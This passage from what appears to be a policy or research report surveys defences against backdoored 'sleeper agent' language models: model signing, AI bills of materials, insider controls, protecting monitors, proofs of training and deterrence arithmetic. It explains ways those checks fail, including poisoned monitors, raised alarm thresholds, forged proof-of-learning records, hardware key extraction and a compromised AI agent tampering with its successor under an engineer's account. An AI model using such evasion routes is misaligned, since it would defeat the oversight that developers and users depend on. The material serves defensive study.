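The bank in the example runs the volunteer's quantised copy, not the signed weights, and the copy's hash is necessarily different. The volunteer could sign that copy too, but Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored copy just as validly. To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

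Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 that contained a model file recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. All left out details of the computing environment, such as compiler settings, partly because the format has no field for them.

Files published without these details can sometimes still be reproduced. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main quantised files from the published information alone. Once they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact quantisation recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A different compiler setting produced identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent. Publishers could therefore close much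 of this gap with little downside.

An exact match would clear only the volunteer of tampering. If someone built the original model to misbehave only after quantisation, repeating that step would produce the same harmful file.

### How many developers sign their models

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes to models on Hugging Face in 2023 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Maven Central, a library of Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1 percent of its files had one, though about a quarter of those signatures were invalid. The libraries' own rules affected how often people signed, but news of major attacks had no measurable effect.

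That count predates the OpenSSF standard. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and some large publishers have since adopted it. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but describes signing as experimental.

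OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Google's Kaggle library as an adopter, but describes its work as an experiment with a prototype. The prototype automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and shows users the result. Automatic signing would probably spread faster than a tool that every author has to learn, especially if libraries required it. These examples show that signing works for large publishers, but they don't show that most developers sign their models.

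The people who run a model also have to check the signature. KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models, normally downloads the weights from online storage each time a server starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that KServe does not check these downloads against a hash or signature, so an intruder who replaced the stored weights could get a different model into service. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed an automatic check that would stop the model from starting if the hashes didn't match.

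### Showing what a server is running

A check at start-up can miss later changes. In Kliukovkin's design, other software with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check, and restarting only the model program would not repeat the check. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing the hash of the model in service with that of the approved version.

A customer who rents a model over the internet can't make this comparison, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. The provider can offer attestation instead. In a typical design, protected hardware hashes the serving program, the weights and the system prompt as they load. It then signs those hashes together with a random number the customer has just sent, so the server can't replay an old answer. The customer compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

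The system prompt needs its own hash because someone could add a trigger to it without changing the weights. A provider that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish only the hash and let an auditor read the prompt. The auditor would also have to examine the serving program, since a malicious one could load the approved prompt and then add text to each conversation.

Parts of this design are already in use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, sends a user's request only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. Linking individual answers to a model is harder. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif writes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. The draft is one person's proposal for such a system and is not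 an official standard.

### A list of ingredients for AI systems

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, so that a company can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group extended the idea to AI in a document that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, presented on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 document has 50 entries in seven groups, some of which would help much more than others to find a sleeper agent.

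| Group and number of entries | What it records | Use against a sleeper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Who wrote the SBOM, when and with what tool | The author's signature exposes later edits to the SBOM |
| System (9) | Components, versions and flows of data | Shows which products contain an affected model |
| Models (13) | Producer, hash, ancestry and training methods | The hash exposes a swap, and the ancestry leads to related models |
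| Datasets (10) | Origin, hash, processing and labelling | Connects a poisoned source to the models trained on it |
| Infrastructure (2) | Supporting software and hardware | Helps only if the attacker got in through these |
| Security (4) | Protective measures, certificates and known vulnerabilities | Can point to a backdoor that someone has already reported |
| Performance (2) | Security test results and measures such as uptime | Very little, unless a test happens to include the trigger |

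The dataset and ancestry entries would be most useful after someone discovers tampering. If researchers found poisoned data in a public code collection, a bank could search its SBOMs for models trained on that collection, then for other models derived from them. Without these entries, it would have to ask every supplier whether its models were affected.

Nothing in the SBOM would have warned the bank beforehand. A dataset poisoned at its source still matches its hash, and the suggested statistics, such as averages and ranges, are unlikely to reveal 250 bad documents among billions. Entries for licences, model size and response times don't help. None of the 50 entries is specifically for the system prompt, though a supplier could describe the prompt under the system's components.

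The supplier also writes the SBOM, and a supplier that planted a backdoor can leave out the dataset responsible for it. An SBOM author without access to the model file may mark its hash as unknown. The Working Group says the entries are voluntary and acknowledges that an SBOM won't protect anyone unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### Advice from eight countries

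The Australian government published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The agencies write that attackers are already poisoning training data, but they don't name a case.

For data, they advise organisations to use reputable sources, keep outside material on isolated systems until they have tested it, and record every later change. They think prevention is often more effective than detection. They also note that a hash only confirms that a dataset matches what its publisher released, so it can't reveal changes made before publication.

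The agencies recommend a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. This is a simple defence against model swaps, provided that servers can load only what is in the registry. The agencies also recommend file formats that store only weights. Some older formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. A weights-only format blocks that attack, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

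Some of the other advice is less effective against sleeper agents. Regular performance tests will show when a model has become worse at its job, but a well-designed backdoor barely changes ordinary scores. The agencies suggest that pruning, compression and fine-tuning can reduce some poisoning, but neither pruning nor fine-tuning reliably removed the backdoors in Li and Kim's experiments.

The agencies also propose training several models on different data and investigating when their answers disagree. A trigger learned from one poisoned dataset would affect only some of the models, so a disagreement could expose it during use. This is one of the few suggestions that work without knowing the trigger, but the models would have to run side by side on real requests. Training extra models is also expensive, and the agencies accept that it may be impractical for lower-risk systems. Banerjee and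 Aarne suggest a cheaper version for governments, which could buy models from several developers and have employees use one model to check another's work.

### Limiting the developer's own staff

Signatures and SBOMs protect a model on its way to users. At the developer, the people who train and release models need access to change them, so the controls have to limit what any one person can do unnoticed.

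**Approval by several people.** Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to training data or data filters, and any release of a new model. Someone else should then verify that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. An engineer who wanted to swap the weights would need an accomplice or a second person's credentials. Approval is much weaker if the reviewer sees only a file name. The reviewer can at least compare hashes for weights, but even a careful reviewer may not notice that a dataset has been poisoned.

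**Tamper-resistant records.** Logs should record who approved a model, what tests it passed and how it was meant to behave. Developers can keep logs and datasets on write-once storage, store copies in different places, and regularly recheck their hashes to detect changes. Investigators can't rely on a log if the administrator whose actions it records can delete it.

**Separation of duties.** The people who train a model shouldn't also control its release, its audits and the logs. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the data filters among several teams, so that no insider learns how the whole system works and can write poisoned data that gets past it. They warn that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who know the whole system.

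#### Executives

A chief executive may be able to override these controls and influence any internal investigation. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as cases in which powerful people faced too little accountability.

Two-person approval restrains an executive only if one of the approvers can refuse without losing their job. A company could give that role to someone who reports to the board, and set up the system to block any release that person hasn't approved. It could also send copies of the logs to an outside auditor as they are written, so that nobody inside could erase them unnoticed. None of this would work if the board and the executive acted together.

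#### AI agents

AI agents increasingly write code and run experiments at the companies that develop them, which gives a compromised agent many chances to tamper with its successor. If it works through an engineer's account, its changes will appear in the logs as the engineer's.

A safer arrangement would give each agent its own account, with access only to the files its task requires and no permission to replace an approved checkpoint. Two copies of the same model should not count as two independent reviewers, because a backdoor in one is also in the other. A human or a model from a different developer would be a better second reviewer, though people may struggle to keep up with the code agents produce.

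### RAND's security levels

How strong these controls need to be depends on the attacker. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Size and length of the operation | Budget |
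|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 experienced people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker already has, such as hacking tools and, for states, legal powers and access to communications networks. Nevo and colleagues expected that protecting against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

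The scale measures protection against theft, but tampering can be much easier. A thief has to move a very large file out of the company unnoticed, while a saboteur may only have to change a few numbers in it, as in Microsoft's Lazarus edit.

A company that has reached Level 4 against theft therefore shouldn't claim Level 4 protection against sabotage, even though some measures help against both. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no equivalent scale for integrity when they wrote their report, and they want NIST to develop voluntary security frameworks that would cover integrity.

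### What developers have published

Frontier developers have mostly described their security as protection against theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, including two-person approval for access to weights, tighter control over changes to its systems and a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers. These measures would also hinder tampering, although another measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the servers, would not.

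Anthropic's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers this standard had to stop. Some of those insiders would be well placed to plant a secret loyalty. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework linked its security recommendations to RAND's levels and also focused mainly on stolen weights.

NVIDIA and IBM give outsiders more to check, because anyone can verify the signatures on their models. But those signatures cover released files and reveal little about who could change the model during training. A developer could give outsiders better evidence by publishing which changes require two people, whether executives can override that requirement, and how often an independent team has tried to make an unauthorised change. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies run such tests on developers' infrastructure, and that private security companies try to poison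 frontier models.

### Protecting the monitors

A developer may guard the main model carefully but neglect the smaller models used to oversee it, such as data filters, AI judges that score audits, and monitors that check an agent's actions during deployment. If an attacker poisons a monitor's training data, the monitor could learn to ignore one kind of misconduct and still do well on ordinary tests.

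Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting data filters by requiring approval from several people and keeping tamper-proof logs. The same rules make sense for other monitors. Developers can also sign each monitor, store it in the registry of approved versions and verify its hash whenever it runs. They should protect its instructions and alarm threshold too, because someone who raises the threshold can stop a monitor from raising alarms without changing its weights.

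A monitor built on a different base model would be partly independent of the model it checks. If both came from the same poisoned pretraining run, the trigger that activates the payload might disable the monitor at the same time. Using a different developer's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because both models could have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

Monitors often compare new behaviour with a record of normal behaviour, but an attacker could also tamper with that record. The eight-nation guidance calls for protecting this reference data, because comparisons with poisoned data are unreliable.

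### What the controls cost

Kliukovkin found that checking a model's files by hashing them during download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, whereas hashing them in a separate pass afterward added up to 53 percent. Hashing during download is therefore practical even for companies that start new servers many times a day.

Recording all of training takes far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might include the weights, data and settings at every training step, but they expect storage to be a serious obstacle. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at normal precision, so saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 million gigabytes for the weights alone. Saving only a 32-byte hash for each step would take about 3 megabytes. The hashes could later confirm that a saved checkpoint was genuine, but they couldn't recover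 a missing one or show whether a change was malicious.

The staff time these controls take is harder to measure. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of the measures impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them, but they don't estimate how large the losses are. As a rough illustration, if 300 researchers each made two changes a day and each change needed a ten-minute review, reviewing would take 100 hours a day, the full-time work of about 12 people. A company could reduce this by requiring a second person's review only for changes to approved datasets, filters, monitors and release checkpoints, and not for small experiments. It would then have to make sure that nothing from those experiments entered a released model without review.

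## Proving how a model was trained

A developer's logs and signed records are its own statements about how it trained a model. Several research groups want to give outsiders evidence they can check themselves that a model's weights came only from the stated data and code. An insider who secretly added documents to the training data, or edited the weights partway through training, could not then produce records that match the finished model.

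Training is a long series of steps, in each of which software uses a batch of data to slightly change the model's weights. Anyone with the starting weights, the data in the right order, the settings and the random numbers could in principle reproduce the model by repeating these steps, but this would take about as much computing power as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that re-ran every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. An auditor therefore has to either repeat just part of the run or rely on a mathematical proof or on hardware that produces verifiable records of what it ran.

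### Replaying stored checkpoints

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking outsourced training. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings, hashes of the data, and which examples were used between checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the trainer's. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such records would take at least as much computing as honest training.

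The two results never match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor accepts any result within a set distance. Forgers can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, describes an earlier forgery by Zhang and colleagues, who invented a series of closely spaced checkpoints leading to the finished weights. They then altered the training data so that replaying it hardly moved the weights, which kept every replay within the tolerance. An auditor could stop this by requiring more frequent checkpoints. Fang and colleagues devised forgeries that worked under a range of audit settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. They also found that auditors who save effort by replaying only the largest changes in the weights let the forger influence which steps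 get checked. They think proving this kind of check secure will require a better theory of deep learning.

Choi and colleagues' scheme, proof-of-training-data, must withstand a forger who spends more on the forgery than honest training would cost. The trainer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints. The starting weights and the order of the data must be derived from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. The trainer therefore can't craft data to push the weights toward particular values, or claim afterwards to have used a different dataset. This also limits the 2022 white-box backdoor, which requires tampering with the random numbers. The trainer can vary the hash only by adding a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion starting points.

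The auditor also tests how well a checkpoint predicts the data it was supposedly just trained on. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the checkpoint shows no such advantage, the training record is probably false. When the auditor tests 1 percent of the data used between consecutive checkpoints, the new tests take about 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the tests detected a record that joined two different training runs and another that contained invented checkpoints.

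The tests are much better at detecting missing data than extra data. Choi and colleagues secretly added code to the training data, equal to 5 percent of one segment. The memory test missed it, because an auditor can't test a model's memory of undisclosed documents. The weights changed by a suspicious amount during that segment, and replaying it confirmed the addition. But the added code was about 0.28 percent of the whole run, more than a thousand times the share that the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues made up of their largest model's training data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, because the trainer doesn't know the data in advance.

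### How many segments to replay

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the trainer tampered with five. An auditor replays 100 at random and always recognises tampering in a segment that they replay. The chance of missing all five is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59,

so the auditor has about a 41 percent chance of catching at least one. To reach 95 percent, they would have to replay about 450 segments, or 45 percent of the run. The result depends heavily on how many segments the trainer tampered with:

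| Tampered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one in 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 950 |
| 5 | 41 percent | 450 |
| 20 | 88 percent | 138 |
| 50 | 99.6 percent | 57 |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching a contractor who cuts corners throughout a job, but they can easily miss a saboteur who tampers with only one segment, which might be enough to insert a backdoor. Someone can edit the weights directly between two training steps. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained fewer tokens than the 491,520 that Choi's GPT-2 model processed in a single step, though they were scattered throughout the training data.

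The calculation also holds only if the trainer commits to the records before learning which segments the auditor will choose. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), Xia, Xu and Wang have the trainer commit to all the records with a hash before a random draw selects the steps to replay.

Xia and colleagues also tried to improve on random selection with software that directs most of the checks to steps where the model's error or weights changed by an unusual amount. When the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five or ten steps, an audit with about a 90 percent chance of selecting a tampered step took 49 or 67 percent less time than with random selection. When the trainer had skipped five updates, none of them stood out, and the audit took 38 percent longer. The researchers chose the number of checks based on where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A careful saboteur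 would also try to make the tampered steps look ordinary, so random selection is safer against sabotage.

### Exact replay

An auditor who replays a segment of training can detect all tampering in it only if honest training would produce exactly the same weights again. Any difference, however small, is then evidence of a false record. Otherwise, the auditor has to allow for small differences, and some of those could be the result of tampering.

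Rounding makes this difficult. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then 1, gives 1. But adding 1 to −65,504 first gives −65,504 again, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it, so adding 65,504 then gives 0. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU add the parts in different orders. Over many training steps, these tiny differences produce different weights.

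*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can reproduce a training run on a different GPU despite numerical differences between the two. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences. When a number falls so close to a rounding boundary that the two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. If the final weights still differ, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the search range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the interval where the runs diverged, and a judge can settle the dispute by repeating only that interval.

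A dishonest trainer could choose the recorded rounding directions to select among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this doesn't give the trainer enough freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they want more research on the question. Their scheme requires the auditor to repeat the whole training run and see all the weights. It doesn't yet cover training spread across many machines, which they left to future work.

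*OPEN-1B* (2026), by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn, extends exact replay to such a run. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs and fixed the order of addition in every sum, including those that combine results from different machines. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single computer and compare its hash with the published one.

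| System | What the researchers replayed or made replayable | Hardware the auditor can use | Time to train, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Two models with 23 and 117 million parameters | Any of three types of Nvidia GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any pretraining step of a model with 1.6 billion parameters | Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | About 5 times |
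| Xia and colleagues | 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | The same type of GPU and the same software | 1.13 to 1.5 times, for 7 billion parameters |

The fivefold overhead is a serious obstacle for large models. Partly because of it, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and their model scored worse on standard tests. They describe their library of fixed-order operations, introduced in *Verde* (2025), as proprietary, so auditors who use it have to place some trust in Gensyn.

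Donaghy and colleagues expect many people to certify a few steps of *OPEN-1B* each, so no single auditor has to replay them all. At the main batch size, 400 billion tokens make about 85,000 steps. If volunteers picked steps at random, they would need around a million replays to cover every step, because they would often repeat each other's work. Someone therefore has to assign the steps, and more than one person should replay each step, since a volunteer could lie about the result.

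Exact replay takes a lot of computing time for auditors too. When Xia and colleagues tested their system on 100 steps of fine-tuning, ten steps were randomly selected for checking. The auditor's software found a false record at the eighth one it checked. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because it had to start from the last checkpoint before each selected step. Training had taken about 363 seconds, and this partial audit took 145.

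*Hawkeye* shifts the extra work from the trainer to the auditor, so the trainer doesn't have to change or slow anything down. Badash and colleagues worked out exactly how three generations of Nvidia GPUs add and round, then wrote software that reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The software matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random test multiplications. However, Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced the other operations in a language model or a complete training run.

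### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them. The trainer's software then translates every operation in a training step into equations and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy them. Anyone can check this proof quickly, so the trainer doesn't have to trust an auditor with secrets. Forging a proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

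The obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. In 2023, *zkDL* described a system that took less than a second to prove each training step for a simple network with 10 million parameters. More complex networks take far longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a system tested on an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes per step for Kaizen and 6 seconds for their own replay method on the same kind of model.

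The largest model for which a training step has been proved appears to be OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (*VeriLoRA*, 2025). The proof covers one fine-tuning step on a single training example, in which only a small adapter is trained and the rest of the model stays fixed. Producing the proof took 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds for the commitments, or about 13 minutes on one GPU. Checking it took 3.7 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving 1,000 steps with 32 examples each would take one GPU almost 300 days. A company could divide that work among many GPUs, so proofs for a small fine-tuning job are conceivable. Pretraining involves far more computation, and Liang and colleagues consider proofs of full training impractical for language models with current techniques.

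One proposal is to prove a model's test score, which is easier than proving how the model was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test questions, and the trainer proves how well the committed model scored. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The method stops a company from passing an audit with one model and claiming the result for another. But the proof covers only the score on those questions, so a sleeper agent would pass unless one of them contained the trigger.

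### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine and its operator. It can provide the same kind of attestation that shows which model a server is running, signed with a key traceable to the manufacturer. For training, the signed report could include hashes of the training program, the dataset, the starting weights and the finished weights. An outsider would only have to check the signature and compare the hashes.

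A large model also needs protected GPUs. Nvidia made this feature generally available on its H100 GPU in June 2024, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and now offers it on the newer Blackwell generation. In the design *C8s* (2026) describes, the GPU produces its own signed evidence, and a checking service verifies it together with the main processor's evidence. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt data in its own memory or on the fast GPU-to-GPU links that training depends on. Blackwell GPUs encrypt both.

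This protection adds little computing overhead compared with exact replay or zero-knowledge proofs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent when a properly configured Blackwell system ran language models, and 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. A large training job could lose more than 1 to 3 percent, because part of the loss depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data.

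The weakness is the signing key. If someone extracts it from a chip, they can sign a report for training that never happened. Researchers have found several ways to do this or to weaken the protection:

- **TEE.fail** reads signals on the connection between a processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that it extracted a certification key from an Intel system and reopened a known leak in AMD's.
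- **Battering RAM**, cited in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), places an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory.
- A third attack, presented in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, needs no physical device. It uses software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

Physical attacks matter more for training than for many other uses. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly fears other customers and remote intruders, but an outsider who doubts an AI developer has to consider that the developer may own the servers and can open them at any time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that manufacturers tend to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed, which is the wrong choice for this purpose. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described. Until that assumption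 is safer, a developer's signed report is much more convincing if someone independent controls access to the machines.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof shows only that the trainer used the declared data and code. If that data was poisoned, a sleeper agent trained on it will still have a valid proof. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the trainer has declared, and Donaghy and colleagues say that a full audit doesn't remove a model's biases. Poisoned data can look harmless, so people might not find it even if every document were published.

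A proof that covers only fine-tuning doesn't rule out a backdoor already present in the base model. If another model wrote some of the training data, auditors would need evidence about that model as well. Someone also has to read the training code, because the proof would still be valid if the approved code contained a malicious instruction.

A complete proof would still rule out direct edits to the weights, undisclosed data and swapped checkpoints. An insider would then have to attack through data or code that auditors can examine. If investigators found a backdoor, they would have the exact dataset to search.

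### Openness and secrecy

Donaghy and colleagues want developers to publish everything. They argue that outsiders can't know what went into a closed model, that open weights reveal little about the data, and that outsiders can't verify even a published recipe unless they can repeat it exactly. With *OPEN-1B*, nobody has to trust Gensyn or an appointed auditor. Gensyn has an interest in this view because it is building a network that trains models on strangers' computers, and it needs a way to check their work.

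Most leading developers treat their data, code and weights as trade secrets. Some also have security reasons for secrecy, because anyone can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published, and poisoners can learn from a published data filter what to avoid. A requirement to publish everything would probably leave out the most capable models, which a saboteur has most reason to attack.

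Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer gives the auditor only hashes of the data and weights, then loads the originals onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The auditor replays the chosen segments there and takes away only the result. If the developer also publishes the hashes, outsiders can confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. They still have to trust the auditor, though using several auditors from rival companies or governments would make collusion harder. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust, but they are far too slow for a whole training run. Trusted hardware is fast enough and could record the parts that nobody replays.

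A secret dataset is harder to check for poisoning. When the data is public, any researcher can search it, including for attacks that nobody knew about during training. If the data is secret, the developer could run agreed filters inside the sealed cluster and prove that it had done so. Outsiders would know what the filters had looked for but could not search for anything else.

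## Whether layered checks make covert sabotage costly

A check that misses some sleeper agents can still discourage people from planting them. Banerjee sets this as the goal in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (The Substrate, May 2026). He thinks defenders have to make planting a secret loyalty hard enough, and the consequences of getting caught severe enough, that a rational attacker won't try, even if it remains possible.

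### The attacker's choice

Suppose the attacker gains V if the attack works, spends C on preparation, has a chance d of getting caught first, and then pays a penalty P. The attack pays when

(1 − d)V − dP − C > 0,

which is the same as saying that d is below (V − C)/(V + P). Nobody has measured these quantities for a real sleeper agent, so the numbers here are only illustrations. If V is 100, P is 50 and C is 10, the attack pays until the chance of detection reaches 90/150, or 60 percent.

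Access controls, signatures and approval by a second person mainly make sabotage harder to carry out, because the attacker has to steal a key or recruit an accomplice. Data audits, tests of the finished model and replays of its training make detection more likely. Tamper-resistant logs do too, and they make the threat of punishment more credible by helping investigators find the culprit. Limits on what the deployed model can do reduce what the attacker stands to gain.

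Detection usually matters more than the penalty, because an attacker who gets caught loses V as well as paying P. In the example, raising d from 50 to 60 percent lowers the attacker's expected gain by 15. Raising the penalty alone would have the same effect only if it rose from 50 to 80. The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty has to be. An auditor who replays 10 of 200 training steps has a 5 percent chance of selecting a single tampered step and a 41 percent chance of selecting at least one of ten. If the tampering costs nothing to prepare, Xia and colleagues' figures imply a penalty of 19 times the gain in the first case and about 1.45 times in the second.

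Repeated audits can catch faults that a single audit misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. One audit has a 32 percent chance of catching a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69 percent chance. This works only if each audit is a fresh chance to find the fault, so repeating an audit won't catch a backdoor that its method can't detect.

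Defenders may also check less when penalties are heavier. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" from game theory. When each inspection costs money, a higher penalty lets the inspector inspect less often, and in the simplest model people cheat as much as before. Researchers dispute how well this holds when the game repeats, but a developer can avoid the problem by committing to a fixed rate of audits.

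The formula assumes that defenders catch the attack before it succeeds. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the company discovers nine months after release that its coding agent is compromised. By then the attacker has gained V, so the calculation becomes V − dP − C. Even with a 94 percent chance of eventual discovery, the attacker in the example has an expected gain of 43. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) describes the same problem in physical supply chains, where a fraudster may install the counterfeit part and receive the money before anyone notices.

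### When checks fail together

Suppose a developer uses four checks, each of which catches half of all attempts. If they fail independently, all four miss only 6.25 percent of attempts (0.5⁴), so together they catch about 94 percent. If a shared weakness makes them all miss the same half, together they catch only 50 percent. With the numbers above, the attacker can expect to lose 51 in the first case and gain 15 in the second.

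A small weakness shared by all the checks makes them much less effective together. Suppose each of the four checks catches half of all attempts, but one attempt in ten exploits a flaw they all share. If the checks miss the other attempts independently, together they catch about 86 percent of all attempts. Adding twenty more checks with the same flaw could never raise that above 90 percent. An attacker who knows about the flaw will exploit it every time and will almost never be caught.

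Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for a programmer who makes a flaw and a reviewer who misses it. It applies equally to two checks. If m₁ and m₂ are their chances of missing a particular attack, then across all attacks

chance that both miss = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂.

The covariance between two checks' misses is zero when their blind spots are unrelated and positive when the same attacks are hard for both. If both checks miss the same half of attacks, the covariance is 0.25, and the chance that both miss an attack is 50 percent, compared with 25 percent if their misses were independent.

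Checks can share a weakness in several ways:

- **Staff.** If one engineer maintains the data filter, plants the test samples and reads the results, a single bribe or stolen password defeats all three.
- **Tools.** Two teams may run separate audits but use the same AI judge to score them. If someone has tampered with the judge, both audits fail.
- **The suspect model.** A monitor built from the model it watches may contain the same backdoor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a safety classifier.

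Hiring a separate company doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have the separate staff, managers and money that a long-standing software verification standard requires, and still license the same AI model. Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

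Combining models still helps, though less than it would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement possible with independent failures, and less than 30 percent when all five came from one model.

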